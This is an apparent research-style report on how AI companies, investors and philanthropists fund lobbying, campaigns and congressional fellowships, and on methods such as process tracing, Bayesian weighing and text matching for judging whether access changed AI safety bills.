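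Understaffed offices have the most to gain from a gift. If the invented office had only 50 hours and the same weights, it would spend 15 on A. If the group gave it 40 hours outright, the office would leave A entirely to the group, and total work on A would rise by 25 hours, about twice the gain in the office with 100. Many state legislators work part-time with few aides, so outside drafting should matter more in their offices than in Congress. But lobbyists also want results, and Hall and Deardorff predict that they will favor allies whose offices get the most done, such as committee chairs, who tend to have more professional staff. A state senator who chairs the committee handling the bill but has no aide who understands how companies train AI models would therefore be close to an ideal target.

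Legislators can also deliberately prompt this help. *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (Ellis and Groll, 2019) models a policymaker and a lobby that can each gather information and pay part of the cost of making policy. Lobbyists in the model choose when to offer help, but policymakers also induce it, and either side can gain an advantage from being short of resources. An office that plainly can't afford to study an issue may get a group to pay for the study, whereas a better-staffed office would have to do its own. When a legislator asks a company for draft language, the request may therefore be a strategy for saving money, and it isn't evidence that the company bought the chance to send the draft.

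Campaign money has a modest role in this account. A contribution may signal that the group is on the legislator's side, or it may get a phone call returned, and the lobbyist can then use the call to offer help instead of asking for a favor. Hall and Deardorff expect money to buy access only to allies. This fits Liu's finding that contributors got in more often with like-minded legislators of their own party, and it suggests what the senior meetings in Kalla and Broockman's experiment could lead to. It also helps explain why some legislators insist, probably sincerely, that lobbyists only give them information. Hall and Deardorff consider it unfair that the free help goes mostly to causes whose supporters can pay for lobbyists.

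The model applies equally to a developer that pays its own lawyers and to a foundation that pays an advocacy group's lawyers. Both make the bills they like easier to work on.

### Do legislators work harder for groups that give or help?

Hall and Wayman (1990) had earlier argued in *Buying Time* that contributions themselves buy effort. They reasoned that researchers had missed the effects of money by looking at floor votes, when donors would do better to pay for a friendly member's time in committee. They studied three House bills from 1982 to 1984, on milk price supports, job training and natural gas prices. Using committee records and staff interviews, they scored how much each member took part, including by speaking, offering amendments and negotiating behind the scenes.

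On all three bills, likely supporters who received more money from interested groups participated more. According to Knowt's *Buying Time*, a set of study notes on the article, going from the least to the most such money moved a member about a quarter of the way up the participation scale on the milk and job training bills. The evidence that money made opponents participate less was weak.

Groups that give money also lobby, so effects attributed to their contributions may have come from the help they gave legislators at the same time. Sixteen years later Hall himself, writing with Deardorff, doubted that the typical PAC contribution of well under $1,000 could buy much of a legislator's time. He called for a test that included both money and lobbying.

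Moscardelli, La Raja and Kraft (2008), in *Buying Time in the Connecticut Legislature Before Clean Elections*, tested this idea in a state legislature but didn't settle it. They studied a 2006 bill against outsourcing that labor unions backed and the state's main business association fought. On the Labor Committee, members who had received more union money participated more. An increase in union money from one standard deviation below the average to one above was associated with a rise in participation of a fifth of the scale. Union money did not predict participation on the two other committees that handled the bill, and unions had not given members of those committees noticeably more than other legislators. Union money also did not reduce participation by the bill's opponents.

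The Labor Committee had only 14 members, which is very few for this kind of statistical analysis. To rule out the possibility that unions simply fund members who already work hard, the three researchers relied on facts that predict who receives union money, including a member's party and lifetime rating from the union federation. This method works only if a pro-union record doesn't make a member more active in any way except through the money, which is hard to believe of someone on a labor committee. The bill passed the House but died in the Senate after a two-hour debate, so whatever extra effort the unions obtained did not produce a law.

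In *What Happens After the Alarm?* (2008), Hall and Miler measured lobbying and contributions separately. They studied a 1997 fight over federal clean air standards and counted the arguments that each of the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee made for or against the standards in letters and hearings. Fifteen of the main lobbyists on the two sides estimated how often they had been in touch with each member's office. Hall and Miler sorted members into allies and opponents using private files that health and environmental groups had compiled more than a month before the lobbying began, so the lobbying couldn't have influenced the sorting.

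Industry lobbyists contacted allies more than three times as often as uncommitted members and almost six times as often as opponents, although industry reportedly spent more than $40 million on the issue and could easily have afforded to lobby uncommitted members more. The more they contacted an ally, the more arguments that ally made against the standards. Contacts with uncommitted members had no such effect. Contributions to allies also had no such effect once the analysis took account of lobbying, although more than half the committee had received $30,000 or more from industry groups.

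The study covers one committee and one dispute, and its contact figures depend on lobbyists' memories. Lobbyists may also have contacted most often the allies who would have spoken up anyway. Hall and Miler checked for this statistically and found no sign of it, but with only 51 people the check could have missed it. Still, this is the better test, and its results favor help over money as the cause of the extra effort. Money may have helped the lobbyists gain access, but the study did not examine that.

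### From a letter to an amendment

A legislator can work hard on a bill without changing its text. Evidence on changes to the text comes mainly from Amy McKay, a political scientist at the University of Exeter, who studies microlegislation, meaning small, technical changes to a bill that benefit a particular interest and draw little notice. McKay (2019) argues in *Buying Amendments?* that contributions should matter most when a single legislator can deliver a private benefit to a group without attracting bad publicity. An amendment to one definition often meets these conditions, while a floor vote almost never does.

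McKay studied the Affordable Care Act, the health reform law that Congress wrote in 2009 and passed in 2010. According to the University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians*, she matched the preferences that 866 groups had sent in writing to the Senate Finance Committee with 564 amendments that senators offered there. She then linked these to contributions by lobbyists and their PACs, members' daily schedules and information about fundraising events.

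McKay found that groups' campaign contributions predicted whether they got what they had asked for. This held whether she compared groups, opposing sides of a dispute, or pairings of one group with one senator, and the relationship was particularly strong for amendments in committee. In *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators*, she found that lobbyists who hosted fundraisers for committee members were four times more likely than others who lobbied the committee to have their requests introduced as amendments. For the published version of that study, *Fundraising for Favors?* (2018), she used plagiarism software to compare groups' letters with senators' amendments and found similar and sometimes identical language.

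In *What do campaign contributions buy?*, McKay found that people who lobbied on health care also favored legislators whose committees were writing the law when making personal contributions, and were more likely to give to them in that period than in others. That timing would be strange if the lobbyists treated politics rather like a charity, as Ansolabehere and his colleagues argued most individual donors do.

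The matching language is strong evidence that senators take proposals from lobbyists' letters and put them into amendments, but weaker evidence that they do so because of money. Lobbyists host fundraisers for senators they like and agree with, and a senator might have offered the same amendment for an equally friendly lobbyist who had never hosted one. The subsidy model predicts copied text even if no money changes hands, because an overworked office has good reason to use a clause that an ally has already written. The fourfold difference also covers only what the committee considered, and those amendments may not have become law.

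A review of McKay's book published by the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, raises two broader objections. The first is that competition between opposing lobbyists produces a great deal of information, which lawmakers can use to make better choices. The second is that total spending on lobbying and campaigns is comparable to what companies spend on advertising yogurt, toothpaste and dish detergent. The first objection is a good one for big public fights, but much less so for microlegislation, where a rival may never notice the change. The second is weak evidence either way, because small sums could mean that lobbyists get little or that favors are cheap.

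Text-comparison software also can't find influence that removes text or prevents anyone from writing it. Spotlight PA's *Access Harrisburg* (2025), a report on political fundraising in Pennsylvania's capital, quotes a researcher who says influence is often invisible, such as "a sentence that is not included in a bill". Several disputes over AI safety laws are about deletions, such as the regulatory power that California's legislators took away from the attorney general. To trace a deletion, a researcher needs the earlier draft and some record of who objected to it.

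### Bills that arrive complete

A group can also write an entire bill and offer it to legislators in many states. The best-known source of these model bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together companies and mostly conservative state legislators. A 2019 investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare state bills with known models. The reporters found more than 10,000 bills introduced over eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely from model legislation, and more than 2,100 of them became law. Industry and conservative groups had written most of the models, and liberal groups had written some.

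*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) found that legislators relied more on ALEC's text when they lacked the resources to develop policy themselves, as the subsidy model predicts for understaffed offices. The finding is a reason to look more closely at drafting in state capitols, where the AI safety laws have passed.

Copied text shows where a law's words came from, which most evidence on lobbying can't do. It doesn't show that anyone paid for access, because a legislator who already wants a policy may look for a ready-made bill. It also doesn't show that the policy would have failed without the model bill, since the legislator might have written something similar. With AI bills, even the source can be unclear, because states borrow from each other. New York's requirements for safety frameworks ended up identical to California's, and matching the text doesn't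 show whether New York's words came from a lobbyist or from California's law. The source is clearer when an interested party publishes its own draft, as Anthropic has done for Congress.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

McKay chose a law that gave health care companies a great deal to fight over, and the model-bill researchers started from text that groups had written. To learn how much lobbying matters in general, researchers need issues that they didn't pick for signs of influence. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) examined the popular belief that organisations' budgets and campaign contributions decide who wins, and the same team published its full results in the book *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). The five political scientists asked a sample of Washington lobbyists which issue they had most recently worked on, then followed the resulting 98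 issues, many of which never made the news, over four years.

Policy had not changed at all by the end on roughly six in ten of the issues. The resources of the competing sides only weakly predicted the outcome, partly because rich and poor groups were often on the same side. Groups that wanted to keep existing policy had a much better chance of success than groups that wanted change, whatever their budgets.

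If that pattern holds for AI, a developer that prefers no safety law starts with the odds in its favor, so a bill's defeat is weak evidence that the developer's spending stopped it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws anyway, which makes frontier AI something of an exception.

The finding is limited as evidence about money in two ways. Existing policy may already favor groups that lobbied successfully years earlier, so a weak link between current resources and current wins doesn't mean that wealth never mattered. Recording one outcome per issue also reveals little about a law's wording, since a company can fail to stop a law and still get one of its definitions narrowed.

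## Who pays for access to the lawmakers writing AI rules, and how much?

Lobbying is the political spending that most directly pays for meetings and drafting, but AI companies and their investors have put far more money into election committees. They have also given to President Trump's inauguration and building projects. On the other side, philanthropists support advocacy groups that sponsor safety bills, and they pay some of the aides who work on AI in Congress. Many published totals count promises as money received, so they need to be read with care.

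### Lobbyists in Washington

The most dependable figures come from quarterly lobbying reports. Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, adds them up for the largest technology companies. The table's 2025 figures are from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, except Anthropic's total, which is from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. The figures for the second quarter of 2026 are from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The first-quarter figures are also Issue One's, as reprinted in Tech Oversight's *How Big Tech Is Subverting the Will of the People*.

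| Federal lobbying, $ million | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 7.1 | almost 6 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 16.62 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 2.6 | about 3 |
| Nvidia | 4.95 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 2.99 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, spent about $2.7 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2025. Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025) reports $650,000 for the first quarter and $790,000 for the second, and Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports $1.3 million for the third. Some of this lobbying was about cryptocurrency.

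OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 23 percent more than in the second, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Those figures imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the table adds up to $4.4 million, so the group must be counting more than Issue One does. The growth rate is therefore safer to use than the total. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

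Meta's total is the largest and the hardest to interpret, because the biggest companies also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, trade and privacy, and the reports don't divide the money by issue. Anthropic's lobbying is more concentrated. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), it focused on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues, in the second quarter of 2026, and its lobbyists met lawmakers in both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department.

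This money pays lobbyists to get meetings and argue for their clients in them. The six companies in the table paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress, and 31 of those worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six. Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists four years earlier. Issue One, whose figures come from official filings, attributes the industry's recent policy wins to the spending, but the filings can't support that conclusion.

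### Hiring people who know the building

Companies also hire former officials, some of whom never register as lobbyists because they advise on strategy and rarely contact officials themselves. OpenAI put Chris Lehane, who had worked in the Clinton White House, in charge of policy, and Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, who had handled technology on President Biden's National Security Council. Under Trump, demand has shifted to people close to him. A lobbying firm with ties to the president became the top earner in 2025, by Bloomberg Government's count. The AI industry chose Taylor Budowich, a senior adviser to Trump's 2020 campaign, to run a $100 million political campaign, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*. Such hires know officials personally, which can get a company's calls returned sooner and by someone more senior.

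People have also moved from the industry into government. David Sacks, a technology investor, became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Trump also appointed Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen to an advisory council on AI. A seat on the council is direct access, but nobody has shown that money obtained it, and a president who wanted the industry's advice might have picked the same four people anyway.

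### Sacramento, Albany and the trade associations

California and New York keep their own lobbying registers. In California, a company that employs lobbyists reports each quarter what it paid them and which bills they worked on, but not how much it paid for work on each bill. The reported total may therefore cover SB 53 along with half a dozen bills on privacy or children's safety. New York asks lobbyists to identify whom they approached, which Congress does not, but New York's reports don't break down spending by bill either.

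The companies do much of their state lobbying through trade associations. When five industry groups asked California legislators to reject or change SB 53, the committee's analysis named the groups but not the members that had asked them to object. A company can therefore oppose a clause without signing anything, and the association's staff can do the drafting. The associations spend small sums on federal lobbying. According to Issue One, TechNet spent $440,000 in the second quarter of 2026 and NetChoice spent $60,000. A company's dues pay for staff time and representation by an organisation that legislators expect to consult.

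### Checks to candidates

Kalla and Broockman's experiment gives direct contributions the best evidence of any channel that money buys access, but they are also the smallest channel because the law caps them. Anthropic set up a PAC in April 2026 to give to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily, with at most $5,000 each a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the legal maximum in 2025 to several Republican members of Congress who had helped the AI industry.

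Federal records don't always show gifts to federal lawmakers. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn, a sitting U.S. senator from Tennessee. Shultz (2026) found in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* that the gift went to her campaign for governor, so it appeared only in state records. Federal records did show Brown's $250,000 gift to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC.

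### The inauguration and the ballroom

There is no cap on gifts to a presidential inauguration or a White House building project. *Robo-Trump* (Claypool, 2025), published by the consumer group Public Citizen, lists gifts of $1 million each from Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Altman personally, and $50,000 from Anthropic. It also lists $23 million from Alphabet, but $22 million of that settled a lawsuit Trump had brought over his suspension from YouTube, and went toward the ballroom that is replacing the East Wing. The settlement may also have bought goodwill.

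The ballroom gifts are harder to add up. The White House has named 37 donors, among them Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Nvidia's chief executive says the company also donated, though it isn't on the list, according to GoLocalProv's *Trump Ballroom Donors Poised to Benefit from AI Plan They Helped Shape*. The Campaign Legal Center, which advocates campaign finance reform, has filed a complaint alleging that Meta, Palantir and more than two dozen other corporations may have broken disclosure laws when they gave to the ballroom and other Trump projects, according to Jacobin's *Dark Money Is Flowing Into Trump's Legacy Projects* (2026).

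Political committees that support the president have received more than either. Tools for Humanity, another company that Altman co-founded, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., the main pro-Trump super PAC, a week before the inauguration. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave it $25 million in the second half of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI's Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026).

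All of this seems to buy goodwill, which matters because the president can sign or veto a federal override of state laws. It is less clear whether it buys meetings. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, notes that Alphabet, Microsoft and Palantir donated to the ballroom and also sent recommendations for the administration's AI Action Plan. But the White House had asked industry and academia in general for recommendations, so sending them didn't require special access. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI executives also signed a safety accord with Trump at the White House on September 29, 2026. But a president seeking such an accord would have had to invite the heads of the main developers regardless of their donations.

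### Three sets of election committees

Leading the Future is a super PAC that favors light regulation and a single federal framework in place of state AI laws. When it started in August 2025, its backers said they had $100 million (Moore, 2025, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*). By April 2026 it had announced more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates (Axios, 2026, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*). Federal filings show much less. In July 2026 the tracker run by Citation Needed, technology writer Molly White's project, listed $75.8 million for the network's three super PACs.

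Nearly all of the money on record came from two sources. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. All of the $25 million received in the first three months of 2026 was venture capital money. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, lists a total of $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz, which is consistent with these figures.

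Part of the gap between $75.8 million and $140 million may be in Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, and part may be pledges that were never paid. In the fall of 2026, Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Claypool's table of political spending, which includes pledges, had already listed him at $50 million.

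Public First Action, a nonprofit on the opposing side, supports AI safeguards and has three super PACs of its own. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded it. By the end of June 2026 it said it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that. In July the company gave another $20 million and said the group may not use either gift to influence elections (*Anthropic is donating another $20 million to Public First Action*, 2026). Anthropic's $40 million is about six times what it spent on federal lobbying from the start of 2025 to the middle of 2026.

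A gift that pays for policy staff frees other donors' money for campaigns, which weakens the restriction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also gave $1 million of his own to the Public First super PAC without that restriction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Citation Needed describes the network as funded mainly by Anthropic, but if the $80 million figure is right, three-quarters of the money raised by June came from others, and the nonprofit doesn't have to name them.

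Meta funds its own political committees, which work mainly in state races. It has set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI, according to a New York Times report cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. That is about two and a half times what it spent on federal lobbying in its record year.

Sector-wide totals depend on which committees are included. Tech Oversight's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) counted $237 million across 17 committees by June. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors. The center wants the courts or the country to undo *Citizens United*, and its report reads as an argument for doing so. It says that gifts to Trump produced clear "returns" in policy influence, and that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for, which goes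 well beyond what the research on contributions supports. It also counts Anthropic's money and Leading the Future's as one industry effort, although the two networks want different laws and have backed opposing sides in the same race.

Donors to a super PAC pay for the power to help or hurt someone at the next election, whereas a contributor to a candidate might be paying for a meeting. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, by Sledge's count in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). A legislator who fears that money may well take a call from the people behind it.

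### Grants and borrowed staff

Philanthropists who worry about catastrophic risks from AI were paying for policy work before any of these committees existed. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's grant records, it gave the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, roughly $9 million in general support in 2022 and 2023. The center's lobbying arm then co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. In 2021, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave cryptocurrency worth about $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for AI regulation. That gift is larger than any of the election totals above, though the institute spends it on research grants and other work as well as advocacy.

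General support of this kind pays for a legislative subsidy, as a company's lobbying budget does. But the donors don't sell AI models, though some have a stake in a company that does, as Moskovitz had through an early investment in Anthropic. The money is also harder for outsiders to trace, since a grant to a charity doesn't appear in lobbying reports unless the charity lobbies enough to register.

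Fellowships go further by placing staff inside congressional offices. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had provided Horizon's startup funding in 2022. Critics told Politico that the network was steering Congress toward speculative long-term dangers and away from rules that would bind the big developers now and address present harms. Some also saw a conflict of interest in Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

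Defenders of the fellowships answer that the host office chooses its fellow and sets the work, that Congress is badly short of people who understand the technology, and that science societies have placed fellows there since the 1970s. Two months later, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

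Senators can turn down a fellow, as defenders point out, but funders decide which subjects come with free help. A fellow who drafts a memo on catastrophic risk already works on the senator's staff and doesn't need a meeting with them. Fellowships therefore buy more access per dollar than any other spending described here, whether the money comes from Moskovitz or Microsoft. Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but did not trace the wording of any provision to one of them.

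## How can anyone tell whether access changed a bill?

Most claims about influence on AI laws, like Politico's reporting on the fellows, don't trace that influence to the wording of a bill. To do that, researchers need dated records of the bill's wording, who wanted it changed, and who talked to whom. They also need a fair way to weigh these records, because companies often ask for changes that lawmakers would have made anyway.

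### What the records leave out

The best place to start is the successive versions of the bill, which legislatures publish, so anyone can find the week a clause disappeared. But the versions don't show who asked for the change, and they begin only when a legislator introduces the bill. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a European think tank executive says the stage before a draft exists may be the most important, because it determines what the law will look like.

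Position letters show what a company or advocacy group asked for, in its own words and with a date. But anyone can send one, so a letter doesn't show that its author got a meeting. It may also differ from what a company says in private. According to Wei and colleagues, many industry players that publicly support regulation of general-purpose AI are much less supportive in private.

Committee analyses, like the one for SB 53, name trade associations but not their members. A leaked draft can reveal text that was later dropped, but the leaker chooses which draft to release, and that draft may have been one aide's idea rather than a serious proposal. Interviews are often the only source on why someone made a change. Lobbyists have a reason to exaggerate their influence, since they sell it, and lawmakers have a reason to play it down, so an account that both sides give is much more credible than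 one from either side alone. Emails between lobbyists and aides would settle many disputes, but the federal Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress, and many state legislatures keep much of their correspondence confidential.

Federal lobbying reports do not name the lawmakers a lobbyist met. *Title 2—The Congress § 1604*, the section of federal law that sets the reports' contents, does not require lobbyists to attach any text they supplied, either. A company whose lawyer wrote half a bill could therefore file the same report as one whose lobbyist only complained about it.

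At the end of 2024, Microsoft paid the lobbying firm West Front Strategies $60,000 for a quarter's work, according to the blogger cainhillier in *Feeling the Elephant*. A single entry in the lobbying report covers AI, cloud computing, supply chain security, privacy, government surveillance and the law on online platforms' liability for users' posts. Nobody can tell from that entry how much of the work concerned AI.

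Lobbyists also don't have to keep documents to support what they file. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, checks a sample each year. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) examined 101 quarterly reports and estimated that lobbyists could document the reported amounts in 94 percent of all reports and everyone who had lobbied in 80 percent. In about 22 percent, lobbyists may not have properly disclosed earlier jobs in Congress or at senior levels of the executive branch, which researchers need to know to trace personal connections. About 7 percent of the separate reports on contributions left out at least one contribution. The law doesn't require GAO to look for people who never registered or to check whether the reports cover all lobbying.

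Researchers have to search lobbying reports for keywords to count AI lobbying. In Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found 3,570 lobbyists who had reported working on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles at least once in 2025. They made up 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. But a lobbyist who mentioned AI once among ten issues counts the same as one who worked on nothing else. Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that the search also missed anyone who wrote "energy infrastructure" and meant data centers.

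cainhillier had the opposite problem. A search for filings on federal preemption returned almost nothing about AI, because most of the earlier ones concerned financial institutions, and "safety" turned up child protection as well as dangerous AI. Word counts are good evidence that AI lobbying has grown fast. They can't support the further claim by Tanglis and O'Grady that the lobbying has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI".

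State lobbying registers can sometimes help establish whether a company had lobbyists in place before a provision was written. Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). Its registered lobbyists are therefore an unlikely source of any New York bill text written before then, although a trade association could have argued for the company's position.

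### Two tests for a causal claim

A law can suit a company without the company having influenced it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's similar point that a match between a federal rule and one group's wishes doesn't by itself establish that the group captured the regulator. To test for influence, political scientists use process tracing, which means working out what a causal claim implies at each step and checking every step against the record.

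Suppose a state senate committee deletes a clause that would have let inspectors enter data centers. Norvane, a fictional AI company, had met with the bill's author, and someone claims the meeting caused the deletion.

The claim can be true only if Norvane wanted the clause removed, the meeting came before the deletion, and the author could change the text or ask someone who could. Political scientists call a requirement like this a hoop test. If the clause vanished a week before Norvane first made contact, the claim is false. If the dates fit, the claim remains possible, but so do similar claims about everyone else who met the author that month. Where nobody has to log meetings, the lack of a logged meeting doesn't refute the claim.

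In a smoking gun test, researchers look for evidence that would nearly prove the claim, such as an email in which the author's aide tells Norvane's lawyer that the clause is being removed at the company's request. According to BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, passing this test strongly supports an explanation and weakens its rivals without ruling them out. Failing it weakens the explanation but doesn't eliminate it. Few such emails become public, so not finding one should count only slightly against the claim.

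Most evidence is less decisive than either of these, and Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh it. Start with a probability of 0.5 that Norvane's access caused the deletion. Then a letter turns up in which Norvane asked for exactly that deletion. Suppose that the chance of finding such a letter is 0.9 if access caused the deletion. If access didn't cause it, the chance is still 0.3, because companies ask for much that lawmakers would do anyway. The new probability is

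(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

Out of 100 such deletions, 60 would come with a letter, and access would have caused 45 of those 60.

If researchers searched properly and found no letter, the probability would fall to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35), or about 0.13. With these numbers, finding no letter is stronger evidence than finding one. That depends on the 0.9, which is too high for a company that leaves its objections to a trade association.

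The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. Leech, Baumgartner and their colleagues found that resources only weakly predicted who won in Washington. Someone persuaded by that finding might start with a probability of 0.2, and the same letter would then raise it only to 0.43.

The aide's email would be much stronger evidence. Suppose such an email surfaces in one in ten cases where access caused the deletion and in one in 500 where it didn't. Finding it would raise the probability that access caused the deletion from 0.75 to more than 0.99, while failing to find it would lower that probability only to 0.73.

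All these numbers are guesses, and nobody has the data to replace them for AI bills. They are still useful because two people who disagree about a case can use them to see whether they differ over the starting point or the evidence. Using them also helps people avoid counting the same evidence twice. A letter from Norvane and a letter from its trade association provide little more evidence than one letter if the same lawyer drafted both.

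The 0.75 is also only the probability that access changed the text. If there is a 0.4 chance that a contribution got Norvane the meeting where it won the deletion, the probability that Norvane bought the change is 0.75 × 0.4, or 0.3.

### Matching text by computer

Software can compare thousands of letters with thousands of clauses to look for influence, but with so many comparisons, even an accurate program produces many false matches. Amy McKay's health reform study had nearly 490,000 possible pairings of a group with an amendment. A program that wrongly matched one in 1,000 unrelated pairs would produce almost 500 false matches in a set that size, and a researcher would have to read every match to weed them out.

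A bill can match a company's letter without copying it, because lawyers reuse standard definitions and legislators copy from other governments. California's threshold of 10^26 computing operations, for example, also appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, so a bill that uses the figure may not have taken it from a company's letter. A shared mistake or odd phrase is much better evidence of copying than a shared paragraph of standard definitions.

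Newer methods compare meaning instead of words, which catches paraphrases but makes it harder to say what a match proves. In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) linked lobby groups' position papers to members' speeches this way. They had no list of true links, so they checked their results against members' retweets of lobby groups and the meetings members had disclosed. Their best method ranked a linked pair above an unlinked one 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

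Suresh and colleagues found it somewhat reassuring that the links matched party ideology, with center-left members close to groups that promote social causes. But the same pattern would appear without any lobbying if members already agreed with those groups.

Other researchers check measures of bill similarity against lobbying records. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) tested a trained language model against how often interest groups listed the same two bills together in their reports. Facebook, for instance, listed two pandemic relief laws. The model's results differed significantly from those of a program that aligns matching passages, so what counts as similar depends partly on the software. Two bills may also be similar only because they cover the same subject, whoever wrote them.

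*Which bills are lobbied?* (2020) assumes that lobbying leaves a recognisable mark on a bill's text, and trains programs to tell lobbied bills from others. A program could do well just by learning which subjects attract lobbyists. The paper also notes that the lobbying records may be incomplete, in which case some bills counted as not lobbied were in fact lobbied.

For a handful of AI safety laws, a person who reads every version and every available letter can do better than any of these programs.

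### What else could explain a change

Anyone who claims that access changed a bill should check at least six other explanations.

| Rival explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The lawmaker's own ideology | She took the same position in earlier bills, votes or speeches, before any contact |
| Technical advice | Engineers, academics or agency staff with nothing to gain pointed out the same flaw |
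| Fear of losing business | Officials worried about jobs and investment, including officials the company never approached |
| A governor's ambitions | The governor treated bills on other industries the same way before an election |
| Public opinion | Polls moved first, or lawmakers from similar districts moved together |
| Events | An accident, a court ruling, a federal order or another state's law came just before the change |

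Some of these explanations can be true even if access also changed the bill. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011), a set of exercises for political scientists, distinguishes explanations that can't both be true from those that work independently. Evidence for one explanation counts against another only in the first case. For example, a governor with national ambitions may want a weaker bill while a company's lobbyist is asking for one, so proof of the governor's ambition doesn't show that the lobbyist had no influence.

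Ideology is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from access, because lobbyists spend most of their time with allies. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already sincerely agree with them, rather than pay anyone to change their view. The two parties also draw on largely separate research. Tran and colleagues cite work by Furnas and others, which found that only 5 percent of the scientific papers used by congressional committees and think tanks were cited by both sides. A lawmaker could therefore reach a company's position by reading her own side's experts.

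When a lawmaker deletes a clause for fear that the industry will lose business, it is hard to tell whether access led her to do it, because the fear may have come from a company's lobbyist or from the news. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies regularly warn policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China.

Technical advice can come from the company itself. If an engineer from Norvane shows an aide that a safety test named in the bill doesn't exist, and the aide removes it, then access changed the bill and probably improved it. Technical advice is a rival explanation to access only if someone else would have pointed out the mistake. Whether a change was good for the public is a separate question from whether access caused it.

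The same checks apply when the suspected source of a change is a foundation. A senator who adds an audit requirement after meeting one of its grantees may have supported audits for years, or may have just read about an accident.

### Studies of the AI industry's influence

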